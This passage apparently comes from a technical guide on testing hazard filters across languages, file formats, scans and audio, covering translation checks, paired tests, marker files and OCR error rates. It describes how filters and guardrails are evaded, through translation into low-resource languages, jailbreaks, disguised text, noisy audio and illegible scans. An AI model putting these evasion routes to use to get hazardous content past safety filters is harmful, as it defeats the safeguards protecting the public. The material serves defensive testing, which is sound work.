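Translators can't leak dangerous content from a harmless proxy set, so the main leakage risk is that test documents reach the developer's training data and make the filter look better than it is. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this contamination is harder to detect in multilingual tests. Most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so a model that trained on the English version has in effect already trained on the translation.

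Some translation systems also refuse to translate alarming text. Joshi and colleagues chose Google's translation service partly because it doesn't refuse harmful examples. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) found in *Translate, then Detect* that Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, sometimes refused to translate toxic comments. Further training on translation lowered its refusal rate in all 17 languages they tested, and the retrained model gave a valid translation of every example that human annotators checked.

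A proxy set of laboratory protocols could trigger the same refusals. If the testers drop the refused documents, they lose the ones that look most hazardous, which would probably have been the easiest for the filter to flag. If they don't notice the refusals, the test set will contain refusal messages labelled as biology, and these will count as misses when the filter doesn't flag them. Searching the translations for very short texts finds most of the refusals.

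A language model can also write the test items directly in each language, without an English original. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *BABELSAFE* for 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory documents in their original languages, then generated prompts and responses that break or respect each rule. The dataset has 51,000 items, 20,000 of them for testing. Five language models labelled each item, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. This filter probably removed many of the hardest borderline cases. In a sample of 80 items per language, human annotators agreed with an average of 81.6% of the labels.

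Generating text this way avoids translation errors, but it rules out a paired test. Each language's items come from its own country's rules, so a Turkish item has no matching English item. If a guard's recall is lower in Turkish, the cause could be the language or the difference in rules.

### Checking that meaning and label survive

Joshi and colleagues used a four-stage pipeline called CultureGuard to turn an English safety dataset into training and test data for a guard. The pipeline includes an automated check of whether labels still hold after translation.

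A language model first separates examples that depend on a particular culture from generic ones, such as a question about how to rob a house. Another model rewrites the culture-bound examples for the target culture, changing names, places, food and festivals. It does this in English, because the researchers considered open models weaker in other languages. Four models then vote on whether each rewritten example is safe, and it stays only if the majority agrees with the original label. Google's service then translates the text into eight languages. To check the translations, the pipeline translates each example back into English, has an English guard label both the original and the back-translation, and discards the example if the labels differ. A language model also rates each translation for qualities such as accuracy and terminology, and the pipeline drops anything below 3.5 out of 5.

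The finished dataset, including synthetic jailbreaks, has 386,661 examples in nine languages. An English-only guard built on the same base model had an average F1 score of 64.2 on eight multilingual tests. A guard trained on translated examples without cultural adaptation scored 81.7. Adaptation raised this to 82.8, the jailbreaks to 83.1 and quality filtering to 84.2. Most of the gain therefore came from training on multilingual data.

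Back-translation is a weaker check for test data than for training data. Joshi and colleagues accept small changes in meaning as long as the safety label stays the same. This is reasonable for training, where a few odd examples among many do little damage, but each faulty document in a test set changes the score directly. The check also keeps only the examples that an English guard labels consistently, and these may be easier than average. Back-translation can also hide errors. For example, a system might translate "primer" (a short piece of DNA) with the Hindi word for an undercoat of paint, then translate that word back as "primer". The English texts would match even though the Hindi was wrong.

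Human checks avoid these problems if they cover enough of the set. Kumar and colleagues asked annotators to review 50 examples per language, with three annotators for each. The average translation score was 81 out of 100. The annotators often disagreed about whether a text was harmful (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance), but the majority's verdict on the English text almost always matched its verdict on the translation (alpha was 0.94). The same annotators judged both versions, which may have encouraged consistent answers. The sample was also split evenly between training and test data, which were translated by different systems, so only about 25 examples per language came from the test set. About a dozen of those were harmful.

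The translation errors that a small sample misses can matter. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how often chatbots refuse harmful requests, using a public set of 315 prompts in ten languages. Native speakers reviewed all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so 11% were flawed even though the set was supposed to have native translations. At least six of the errors were severe, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car" and "roofie a drink" becoming "steal a drink".

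If severe errors are that rare, about 6 in 945, a random sample of 100 translations would contain none of them about half the time. Even if a sample of 100 has no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. Some sets are so large that they can only be sampled. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) translated 7,745 English questions into seven languages, producing more than 54,000 translations, so a 3% error rate would mean about 1,600 wrong translations. Checking every item lets testers find and correct the wrong translations, while a sample only estimates how many there are. For a proxy set of a few hundred documents per language, checking everything is feasible, and one reader with a scientific background is likely to catch more errors than three without.

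Replacing these readers with language models may save money, but the models' judgement varies by language. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested models' safeguards in five categories of harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports that automated judgements differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

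Zhang and colleagues had better results with a newer judge, GPT-5.2. It agreed substantially with human evaluators, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.80 to 0.83. The evaluators were two of the researchers, who had help from native speakers in only three of the languages and relied on Google Translate for the others. Machine translation could hide the errors in nuance that the Singapore exercise detected. Testers who use a model to label documents should therefore compare its labels with those of native experts separately in each language, as the Frontier Model Forum advises.

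### How translation changes measured recall

Even a translation that passes these checks can give the wrong recall. It may contain technical terms that no native writer would use, and a classifier trained on native text may not recognise them, which makes the measured recall too low. The measured recall can also be too high if the translation keeps English terms where native authors would use their own.

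The second error is most serious when the filter starts with a keyword list. An English list like the one O'Brien and colleagues used can still match some documents in other languages, because scientific writing often mixes in English words. Suppose machine-translated Hindi pages keep an average of six English terms each, while Hindi authors write most of those terms in Devanagari. Many translated pages would match the list and reach the classifier, but the native pages would not. Before running the filter, testers can check what share of each kind of page contains enough listed terms to reach the classifier. If the shares differ widely, the translated set can't replace native text in tests of that stage.

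Translationese is the unnatural wording of translated text, such as English word order carried over into Hindi. It can inflate a filter's score on a translated test set if the filter was also trained on translations. Kumar and colleagues trained one guard only on translated examples, another only on real users' chatbot conversations in various languages, and a third on both. On their own translated test set, the guards' F1 scores were 85.0, 64.7 and 83.8, in that order. On a separate group of toxicity and safety datasets, their recall was 79.8, 82.3 and 81.3. The guard trained on translations scored 20 points higher than the guard trained on conversations when the test resembled its training data, and slightly lower on the other group. Translationese probably isn't the only reason, because the two kinds of training data also covered different topics and were labelled by different methods.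 But a developer who trains and tests on translations from the same source should expect an inflated score.

Register, meaning how formal or technical the wording is, causes a similar problem. When Zhao and colleagues rewrote plain rule-breaking questions as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, the recall of one PolyGuard model fell from 0.67 to 0.21. The drop is an average over all their languages, including English, so it isn't an effect of translation. Register matters here because hazardous documents are likely to be in technical prose, and a translation system that puts them into everyday language might make them easier or harder to flag.

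People often mix languages within a document, especially in technical writing. The evidence is inconsistent on whether mixed text is the hardest for a filter. On one set of prompts, Kumar and colleagues' best guard had an F1 score of 87.9 in English, 83.0 in full translation and 85.1 in mixed text. An older guard scored 83.0, 42.5 and 74.1. The remaining English words probably helped both guards. On a different set, the first guard's score fell from 94.1 in English to 88.6 in mixed text. Testers should include mixed documents as a separate group and shouldn't assume that recall on them lies between the recalls for the two languages.

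To cover alternative scripts, testers can convert a translated document from Devanagari to Latin letters with a fixed set of rules. This takes little effort, but people who write Hindi in Latin letters spell it in many ways, so some of these documents should come from native writers.

Finally, a label can become wrong even when the translation is right. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same information may be more dangerous in a country with few controls on access to biological materials. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to examine 30 perfectly translated prompts that models had handled very differently from the English versions. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, and in five of those the request seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone. The sample is small, and culture probably matters less for laboratory protocols than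 for insults. If a filter applies one written policy worldwide, labels should follow that policy, and testers can leave regional differences to whoever writes it.

Some labels are wrong before a test set is translated, and translating the set into nine languages copies each mistake nine times. Zhang and colleagues presented all 315 English prompts in their set as harmful, but a language model rated 45 of them as harmless or mostly harmless.

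### Filters that translate before they classify

Some filters translate every document into English and then run an English classifier, so the developer doesn't have to collect labelled data in each language. Bell and colleagues compared this approach with classifying the original text directly, using toxicity datasets in 17 languages. The datasets contained comments and social media posts that people had written and labelled, so the text was free of translationese.

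Bell and colleagues compared classifying text directly with translating it into English first. Translating first gave better results in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on data from the same source as the test, but in only three of seven when one had. For each language, they compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best direct classifier, which favored translation because there were more combinations to choose from. When they used the same multilingual classifier for both methods, translating first still gave better results in 12 of 16 languages. The benefit was greater in languages with more text on the web and better machine translation.

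These results make translation a reasonable design for a hazard filter in well-resourced languages. They don't show what recall the filter would have, because Bell and colleagues compared the systems by AUROC. Toxic comments are also short and informal, while a hazardous document may depend on a few technical terms that the translator has to translate correctly.

A translated test set can badly overstate the recall of a filter that translates text into English before classifying it. If testers translate an English protocol into Hindi with the same system the filter uses, the classifier will probably receive something close to the original, because the system tends to reverse its own word choices. Measured recall in Hindi will then be almost the same as in English. But a page by a Hindi author may contain terms and abbreviations that the system translates badly, and the filter may miss it.

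If a filter translates text before checking it, testers can find out which translation system it uses and choose another for the test set, preferably from a different developer. They can also have people translate some of the same documents and compare the results. If the filter flags 93% of the documents translated by its own system and 82% of the same documents translated by people, the 11-point difference estimates how much the shared system inflates recall. This comparison is useful even when the test set was translated by a different system, because both systems may have learned from the same public translations.

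### Paired tests against English

In a paired test, each document goes through the filter in English and in the other language, with the same threshold. Suppose a team runs 300 ordinary biology pages and their Hindi translations through the topical stage of its filter and gets the following results, which are invented.

| | Flagged in Hindi | Not flagged in Hindi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in English | 240 | 45 | 285 |
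| Not flagged in English | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 246 | 54 | 300 |

Recall on biology is 95% in English and 82% in Hindi. The 13-point gap comes entirely from the 51 pages on which the decisions differ. The filter caught 45 of them only in English and 6 only in Hindi, a net difference of 39 out of 300 pages. The team can also use these pages to find the cause. It might discover that 24 of the 45 never reached the classifier because they contained too few English keywords, that 9 had a serious translation error, and that 12 were translated accurately but scored just below the classifier's threshold. Adding Hindi terms to the keyword list would address the first problem, and a lower threshold for Hindi might address the third, but the translation errors are a fault in the test.

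The team shouldn't delete only those nine pages. Doing so would raise Hindi recall to 84.5% (246 of 291), but nobody has checked the translations of the pages that the filter flagged, and some of those may be just as bad and should also be deleted. To avoid this bias, the reader should check every translation before anyone runs the filter.

The harmless documents need translating too, because a filter that blocked all Hindi text would have perfect recall. One small guard in Zhao and colleagues' tests flagged about 45% of the unsafe items and about 45% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Judged on recall alone, it would look better than several guards that rarely raised false alarms.

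Some chatbots give more unsafe answers in English than in other languages. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of chatbots from five families, asking each for ten answers to every prompt in every language. They found that 22 configurations were most vulnerable in English, though they had expected more unsafe answers in low-resource languages. In one family, the rate of unsafe answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in the language where it was lowest. Many of the 22 configurations are the same model with different randomness settings, so they represent fewer than 22 independent models. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were also most vulnerable in English, although these were partly from a different family of models.

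These results concern models' refusals, and filters can fail differently. If a chatbot doesn't understand a request in Javanese, it may give a useless answer that counts as safe, though Zhang and colleagues found that this explained very little of the reversal in the family in question. If a filter doesn't understand a document in Javanese, it will probably pass the document to a model that may understand it better. Filters are therefore still more likely to do worse in low-resource languages, but the team should design its test to detect a gap in either direction.

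Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to separate the causes of a gap. They model the probability of a safe response as

P = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is θ, and δ is its particular strength or weakness in the language. On the other side, β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

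A prompt with a high τ is unusually hard in one language for models in general, so its translation is worth checking. The six severe mistranslations were among the 50 prompts with the highest τ. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall, so a few bad translations produce outliers, while most of the differences have other causes. Prompts about theft and weapons were common among those with high τ, and prompts about abstract harms such as discrimination were less common. If this also holds for filters, hazardous technical documents may show larger gaps between languages than general safety benchmarks do.

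Estimating all these quantities requires results from many systems. A team with one filter can't tell whether a language is hard for filters in general or its own filter is weak in it. Running the same pairs through several open-weight classifiers can partly distinguish these cases. If they all flag a page in English and all miss it in Hindi, the translation is the first thing to check.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test set. Kumar and colleagues' best guard had these F1 scores on four public sets.

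| Test set | Method of translation | English | Other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Google Translate | 74.4 | 69.5 | 4.9 |
| MultiJail | Native translators | 93.9 | 86.4 | 7.5 |
| RTP-LX | Human translators | 91.3 | 83.2 | 8.1 |
| XSafety | Google Translate | 72.1 | 35.3 | 36.8 |

The same guard loses 5 points on one set and 37 on another. Both sets were translated with Google Translate, so the translation method can't be the whole explanation. The sets differ in their languages, subjects, length and labels, and F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful items. A report that a filter "loses 8 points outside English" therefore means little without a description of the test set.

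Part of the gap may come from inside the classifier, at least when the filter is a probe. Upadhyaya and Sikdar searched three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for activity patterns associated with harmful responses and for patterns associated with the prompt's language. In the Llama and Qwen models, the two kinds of pattern overlapped most in the late layers, where the safety signal was strongest. In the Gemma model, they were largely separate. A probe trained on English text may therefore lose more recall in Hindi on one model than on another, so a developer who moves a probe to a new model should repeat the multilingual tests.

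Finally, the team can reverse its paired test by collecting 100 biology pages by Hindi authors, having professionals translate them into English, and running the filter on both versions. Suppose the filter flags 93 of the English pages and 70 of the Hindi ones. That gap is 23 points, compared with 13 when the documents started in English. Chance could explain some of the difference, and the Hindi pages may cover different topics. But if the gap stays wider as the team adds pages, the translated Hindi was probably easier for the filter than the Hindi on the web, and the lower flag rate from the original Hindi pages is the better estimate for that cell.

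## Testing file formats, scans, images and audio

A web page that has been printed and scanned still has the same words, but a hazard filter's classifier may receive all of them, a garbled half or none. Testers can study most of this with harmless documents, because they first need to find out whether a format's text reaches the classifier at all, which they can check with marker files. They can then measure how much of the text survives extraction, and finally run the same document through the filter in several formats to see how often the decision changes.

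### Marker files

Marker files contain a string that the operator has told the filter to flag. Antivirus companies have used the same idea since the early 1990s. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), describes a file of 68 printable characters that most antivirus products report as a virus, though it isn't one. Users can therefore check that their software is running without handling a real virus. Testing with a real virus, EICAR says, would be like lighting a fire in an office bin to test the smoke detector. EICAR also supplies the file inside a zip archive, and that archive inside another, so users can check whether their scanner opens archives and how many layers deep it goes.

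Didier Stevens, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, describes a program that places the test file inside a ZIP file, a PDF and an Excel file. *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware*, a web page from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), starts downloading the test file as soon as a browser opens the page. A team testing a hazard filter should likewise send markers by every route its system uses, such as search results, uploads and the output of other tools, since the filter may not run on all of them.

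The EICAR string would be a poor marker for scans or speech, because it mixes capitals, digits and punctuation without spaces, and one misread character breaks it. Four ordinary words in an unlikely order, such as "walrus ladder cobalt teapot", are easier for software to recognise, and a person can read them aloud. One file can test a table, a caption and a footnote at once if each contains different marker words. Hindi files need a marker in Devanagari, because a Latin one only shows that the extractor can read Latin letters.

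The flagging rule should search the text that the classifier receives. If it searched the raw file, it would find the marker in a web page's code even if text extraction had discarded that part of the page. If a filter has several stages, the rule has to run at each one.

| Where the team puts the marker | What a miss suggests |
|---|---|
| Body text of a web page or PDF | The filter doesn't run on this route or format |
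| Last page of a long file | The system cuts long files short |
| Table, caption, footnote or page header | Extraction drops parts of the page |
| Slide notes, comments or image descriptions | Extraction reads only the visible text |
| Attachment, archive, or archive inside an archive | The system doesn't open containers, or stops at a certain depth |
| Scanned page, or picture on a slide | Character recognition doesn't run, or fails |
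| Speech, subtitles or on-screen text in a video | The system processes only some of the tracks |

After each miss, the team should ask the model to repeat the marker. If the model can, text in that location bypasses the filter and reaches the model. If it can't, the filter has missed nothing that the model could use. The team should also test a copy of each file without the marker, because a system that blocks every file it can't read would otherwise appear to pass.

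Passing a marker test proves very little about the classifier. According to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), the EICAR file is an installation check, and detecting it doesn't prove that a product detects any real virus. Similarly, a hazard filter with a useless classifier would still flag every marker, because a simple text search finds them. AMTSO also warns against testing products with altered versions of the EICAR string, since a scanner that ignores them is behaving correctly. A hazard filter that ignores a misspelled marker is also behaving correctly, so this test can't show how well its classifier handles spelling errors.

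Markers can also help harmful files evade detection. AMTSO reports that a worm known as Bat/Bwg began with the EICAR string, and many antivirus products mistook it for the harmless test file. A hazard filter should therefore classify the rest of any document that contains a marker, and nobody should release a blocked document just because the log labels it "test marker".

Some filters send documents to a classifier on another server. A marker that only this classifier recognises would show whether documents reach it. AMTSO describes a similar test for antivirus products, in which each company can supply its own "CloudCar", a file that only its online service detects. The product must flag the file when connected and must not flag it when disconnected. Outside testers can't make the classifier recognise a new marker, so they need one from the developer or a proxy document that the filter reliably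 flags when it is submitted as plain text.

### How much of the text survives

A marker can get through even if the rest of the page is garbage. To measure the damage, testers start with documents whose exact text they know, convert them to the format, run the system's own extractor and compare the results. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025), a study of Italian court judgments, gives the standard definition of the character error rate:

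CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted characters, D the number of missing ones, I the number of extra ones, and N the number of characters in the original. The word error rate applies the same formula to words. Suppose a brewing recipe contains "mash at 67 °C for 60 min" and the extractor returns "mash at 61 C for 60 min". Two of the 24 characters are wrong, so the character error rate is 8%. Two of the seven words are wrong, so the word error rate is 29%.

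Neither measure shows whether the words that matter to a filter were extracted correctly, so testers can also list the technical terms in each document and count how many appear intact in the extracted text. These terms are often harder for OCR to read than ordinary prose because they mix letters, digits and symbols. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) attributes 23.9% of the errors in its baseline tests to confusion between numbers and letters and 17.1% to misread special characters.

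Even a low rate of character errors can make a keyword list miss many terms. If 2% of characters are wrong and the errors fall at random, a 12-letter term survives intact 78% of the time. Under O'Brien and colleagues' two-term minimum, a note with exactly two listed terms of that length would reach the classifier only 62% of the time, while a page with six would almost always reach it. Real errors tend to cluster on damaged parts of a page, so these figures are only a rough guide, but short documents are clearly more likely to be missed.

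A classifier that weighs all the words tolerates more errors, though they affect it more on short texts too. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) tested how transcription errors in ancient Greek papyri affect software that sorts the texts by type. On error-free text, the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.92 on papyri of under 100 letters and 0.91 on longer ones. At a character error rate of 10%, it kept 89% of its score on the short papyri and 98% on the longer ones. The classifier relied on word and character statistics, so a neural network might respond differently. Developers can test their own filter without scanning anything, by adding errors to clean text. *Revise* (2026) adds errors to characters, words and page structure in this way to train software that corrects extracted text.

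Newer extractors use vision-language models, which generate text from images and can produce fluent text that isn't on the page. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) discusses this problem in a study of historical Uruguayan documents. Most earlier research on the effects of transcription errors covered older software, which misreads, drops or adds characters. Testers should therefore also count the technical terms that appear in the extracted text but not in the original, since an invented term could cause a false alarm and an invented harmless sentence could hide a hazard.

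The test scans should be about as poor in quality as the scans the system retrieves. Retrieved scans have no original text to compare against, but *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a small model that estimates the error rate without one by marking words that are probably recognition errors. The team can run such a tool on its test scans and on a sample of retrieved ones to check whether the test is too easy.

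### What the document-parsing benchmarks show

Several public benchmarks measure document parsing, which converts a page into text with its tables, formulas and reading order. Scores depend heavily on the type of page. *OmniDocBench* (2024) covers nine types of PDF page, including textbooks, newspapers and handwritten notes. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the leading systems score almost 97 out of 100 on version 1.6, which has 1,651 pages. But *FinixDoc* (2026), a paper on financial documents, describes the conditions in version 1.5 as relatively clean and digitally native.

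The *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) describes how the text recognition model's developers made a harder version of the test by printing the pages, folding or bending them, and photographing them in varied light. On these photographs, the five specialised models that the Xiaomi report compares score between 77 and 85. Two of them score almost the same overall (77.1 and 77.6), but their text error rates are 0.40 and 0.20. The overall score also includes formulas and tables, so a team choosing an extractor for a filter should look at the text error rate.

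A second benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, has 1,400 PDF pages and more than 7,000 pass-or-fail tests, according to the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026). The table shows the pass rates that *dots.ocr* (2025) reports for three systems.

| Type of test | dots.ocr | olmOCR v0.1.75 | Mistral OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 99.5% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Tables | 88.3% | 71.0% | 60.6% |
| Multiple columns | 82.4% | 78.3% | 71.3% |
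| Long passages in tiny print | 81.2% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Old scans | 40.9% | 42.2% | 29.3% |
| Overall | 79.1% | 75.5% | 72.0% |

The overall rates differ by only seven points, but each system fails more than half of the tests on old scans. These results are from 2025, and newer systems may do better. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes the benchmark as an English-language one, which limits its scope.

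The most useful evidence on other scripts comes from *MDPBench*, by Li, Lin and colleagues (2026). They collected 850 digital pages in 17 languages, printed each page or displayed it on a screen, and photographed it three times, twice indoors and once outdoors. Models scored an average of 17.8 points lower on the photographs than on the digital pages, and 14.0 points lower in non-Latin scripts than in Latin ones. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the 23 systems, with digital pages and photographs combined.

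| System | English | Chinese | Russian | Hindi | Arabic | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.6 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 80.6 |
| dots.mocr | 87.4 | 84.6 | 71.2 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 77.9 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 76.0 | 67.7 | 71.3 | 68.4 |
| GLM-OCR | 84.5 | 78.5 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 21.7 | 27.4 |
| MinerU-2.5-VLM | 78.4 | 72.9 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 11.3 |

GLM-OCR scored highest of the five models the Xiaomi report compared on photographed pages, but that test covers only English and Chinese. In Li and colleagues' results, its Hindi score is less than half its English score. If a system uses a model like MinerU-2.5-VLM to extract text for the classifier but gives the page image to a model like Gemini 3 Pro, the filter will miss most hazardous Hindi scans that the second model can read.

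These figures can help a team decide which cells to test first, but they can't replace a test of its own extractor. Li and colleagues leave out headers, footers, page numbers and footnotes, for example, so an extractor that discards footnotes loses no points. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) lists other new benchmarks, including one reported to cover 149 languages with about 1,300 pages, an average of fewer than nine per language.

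### One document in several formats

The third test is a paired test. The team renders one proxy document as a web page, a PDF, a scan, a set of slides and a recording, runs every version through the filter, and counts the decisions that change. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It is useful when testers don't know the correct output for an input but do know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Here, the filter should make the same decision about the same text in any format.

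Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied metamorphic testing to software that screens social media posts for abuse, spam and pornography. They studied 2,000 real messages, found eleven ways in which people disguise forbidden text, and applied those changes to messages that the software had already flagged. They then calculated the error finding rate:

error finding rate = misclassified test cases / all generated test cases

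For the most effective disguise, the rate was 83.9% for Google's product, 82.5% for Huawei's and just over 50% for Baidu's. The people who wrote these messages were trying to evade the software, so the rates don't predict what happens when an ordinary document becomes a PDF. One of the disguises resembles an ordinary web page because it surrounds a toxic sentence with harmless ones. Huawei's software still flagged every message disguised this way, while Google's missed 42% of the abusive ones and 50% of the pornographic ones.

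Testers calculate the error finding rate only on originals that the software flagged, so it isn't one minus recall. Huawei's product flagged only 598 of 1,515 abusive messages before anyone altered them, and the other 917 don't count towards the rate. A format test should report the share of documents flagged in each version, as well as the number that went from flagged to missed or from missed to flagged.

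*Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used the same method across media. The researchers took 20 toxic sentences in each of three categories and made two videos from each sentence, one showing it as text and the other playing it as synthetic speech. Commercial video moderation products flagged 94.7% of the text videos and 84.2% of the speech videos. Some products in the study, from Amazon and Google, didn't analyse sound at all, which a spoken marker would have revealed. After the researchers moved the picture and text from the left of the screen to the right, 3.2% of videos escaped detection.

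Recordings vary in quality as much as scans do. In *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered toxic recordings and tested five commercial products, most of which appear to transcribe the speech and then classify the text. The average error finding rates ranged from 16.7% to 51.1%. These averages include some effects that are rare in ordinary recordings, so the results for individual effects are more useful for testing a hazard filter. Compressing the volume range let at most 9% of recordings escape detection, and adding noise let at most 38% escape. Echo let between 3% and 69% escape, depending on the product and the type of content. A team that tests only clean synthetic speech would miss most of these failures, so it should add background noise and room echo to some recordings and have people read other test items aloud.

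A person should check a sample of the converted documents in every format. Wang, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to rate 2,000 pairs of original and altered recordings, and the altered ones scored an average of 4.91 out of 5 for still being toxic. For technical documents, the reviewer should check whether someone can still read or hear the procedure. If neither people nor the model can make out a scan, a filter that passes it does no harm, so the team should leave that scan out of the test.

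Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a drop in recall. A team could test the same page as a web page, a PDF with a text layer, a clean image and a photograph of a printout, in that order. If recall falls between the web page and the PDF, the cause is probably how the extractor handles layout. A fall between the clean image and the photograph suggests that image quality is the cause.

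### Filters that read images or audio directly

Some filters classify the image or sound directly, without extracting text first. The team then can't calculate a character error rate or search for a marker string, because there is no extracted text. If the classifier follows a written policy, the team can add a clause that forbids the marker words. Otherwise, the team needs a harmless document that the filter is known to flag in text form.

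Paired tests work the same way for both kinds of filter, but a good result in one medium is weak evidence of a good result in another. *Omni-UBench* (2026) measured the recall of 15 guards for AI systems that accept text, images and sound. On audio alone, the guards caught between 35% and 99% of harmful inputs, with an average of 90%. Two guards that caught 93% and 95% on audio caught only 46% and 44% of harmful inputs that combined text and images. These guards screen users' queries, not retrieved documents.

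Filters that read images or audio directly can also raise false alarms. *Omni-UBench* masked the content of text-and-image inputs and found that one model still labelled 19% of them as unsafe. Tests of these filters should include blank pages and silent recordings to check whether some of the measured recall comes from the filter reacting to the format.

Testers can convert an existing labelled text set to speech, as *OmniGuard* (2025) did with the safety prompts in WildGuardMix. A guard trained without any text did worse on this spoken set, which suggests that a filter's ability to judge speech depends partly on what it has learned from text. For filters that transcribe speech first, *AudioGuard* (2026) reports that a text classifier judged spoken content more accurately after its developers added a step that converts text to speech and back.

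With both kinds of filter, the team should record the filter's own decision as well as whether the system refused to answer. The model may refuse by itself, as *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows by studying what share of a system's refusals come from its guardrail. It also reports that early in 2026, content inside images was safer than the same content as text, even without a guardrail, but that the difference had disappeared by August. Testers who had attributed the earlier refusals to a filter would have seen its measured recall fall after the models changed.

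### Splitting a loss between extraction and classification

Suppose a team runs 400 ordinary biology pages through the topical stage of a filter that reads extracted text, once as web pages and once as scans. The filter flags 380 of the web pages (0.95) and 320 of the scans (0.80). The team wants to know how much of the 15-point loss comes from extraction and how much from the classifier, because the fixes differ.

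Before looking at the decisions, the team defines a scan as legible if at least 80% of its technical terms remain after extraction. It then sorts the pages by this definition (the numbers are invented).

| | Pages | Flagged as web page | Flagged as scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan legible | 350 | 332 | 320 |
| Scan not legible | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 380 | 320 |

Extraction causes 48 of the 60 lost pages, or 12 points, and classification causes the other 12, or 3 points. Extraction handles 0.875 of the scans correctly and the classifier flags 0.914 of the legible ones, so the full chain flags 0.80 of the scans. The classifier flags 0.949 of the same 350 pages when it reads their web versions, so it does slightly worse on extracted text than on clean text.

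The 12 pages are a net figure, so the filter might have lost 18 legible pages and flagged 6 others only as scans, perhaps because the extractor dropped menus and biology made up more of the remaining text. The error finding rate would then be 66 of 380, or 17%. To see why the 18 pages failed, the team can correct the misread characters by hand and run the text again. If a page still isn't flagged, the likely cause is the reading order or the way the system split the text into passages.

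A stricter legibility rule would move some pages from the first row to the second and attribute more of the loss to extraction. The team can try two or three rules and report the range of results.

A better extractor could recover up to 12 points. Blocking every illegible scan would raise the share flagged to 370 of 400 (0.925), but would also block any harmless scans that are equally illegible. Lowering the threshold for scans could recover at most a few points, because a classifier can't detect biology when the extractor returns no text. Developers can also train the classifier on damaged text. When Wang, Huang and colleagues retrained an abuse classifier on 300 disguised messages that had fooled it, the rates at which such messages fooled it fell from between 12% and 81% to below 6%, though they tested it on the same kinds of disguise.

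This split isn't possible if the filter reads images directly, but the team can use a clean image of each page as an intermediate step. If the filter flags 380 of 400 web pages, 360 of the clean images and 320 of the photographs, its detection rate falls 5 points because it reads an image instead of text and another 10 points because the photograph is of poorer quality.

### When script and format interact

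Estimating recall on Hindi scans from existing results can give a figure that is much too high, because the extractor may read Devanagari much less well than English. In the earlier invented example, the filter's topical stage flagged 95% of English web pages and 82% of Hindi ones. If scanning reduced both by the same proportion, the filter would flag about 69% of Hindi scans. But if only half of the Hindi scans are legible to the extractor and the classifier flags 79% of those, the filter would flag about 40%.

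The published results suggest that such gaps are common. Li and colleagues tested text recognition alone on blocks of text from digital pages. The error rate of PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 was 0.019 in English and 0.224 in Hindi, so a classifier would receive nearly clean English text but Hindi text with more than a fifth of its characters wrong. Most systems had little trouble finding the text on the page. MinerU-2.5-VLM located the text blocks in Hindi, Arabic and Russian about as well as in English, but its overall score was below 10 in each of those three languages.

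Each script also has typical errors, which affect different parts of a filter. In Hindi, models often keep the base letters and drop the vowel signs. That changes few characters but many words, so keyword matching gets worse by more than the character error rate would indicate. In Russian, models replace Cyrillic letters with Latin letters that look the same. A person checking the output wouldn't notice, but a Cyrillic keyword would no longer match, so testers need to compare character codes. In Thai, which doesn't put spaces between words, models insert spaces that split terms.

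Some models read two-column Arabic pages from left to right, although the right-hand column comes first. The words may all be correct, so a keyword list would still work, but a classifier that judges a procedure by the order of its steps would receive them scrambled. Counting technical terms would miss this error, so testers should check reading order separately in Arabic.

Li and colleagues report scores by language and scores for photographs, but not for photographs in each language, so teams have to measure cells such as photographed Hindi pages themselves. They can run markers in every cell, since each takes only a few files, and measure extraction wherever the markers get through. They can then start the full paired test with the cells where the fewest technical terms survive extraction.

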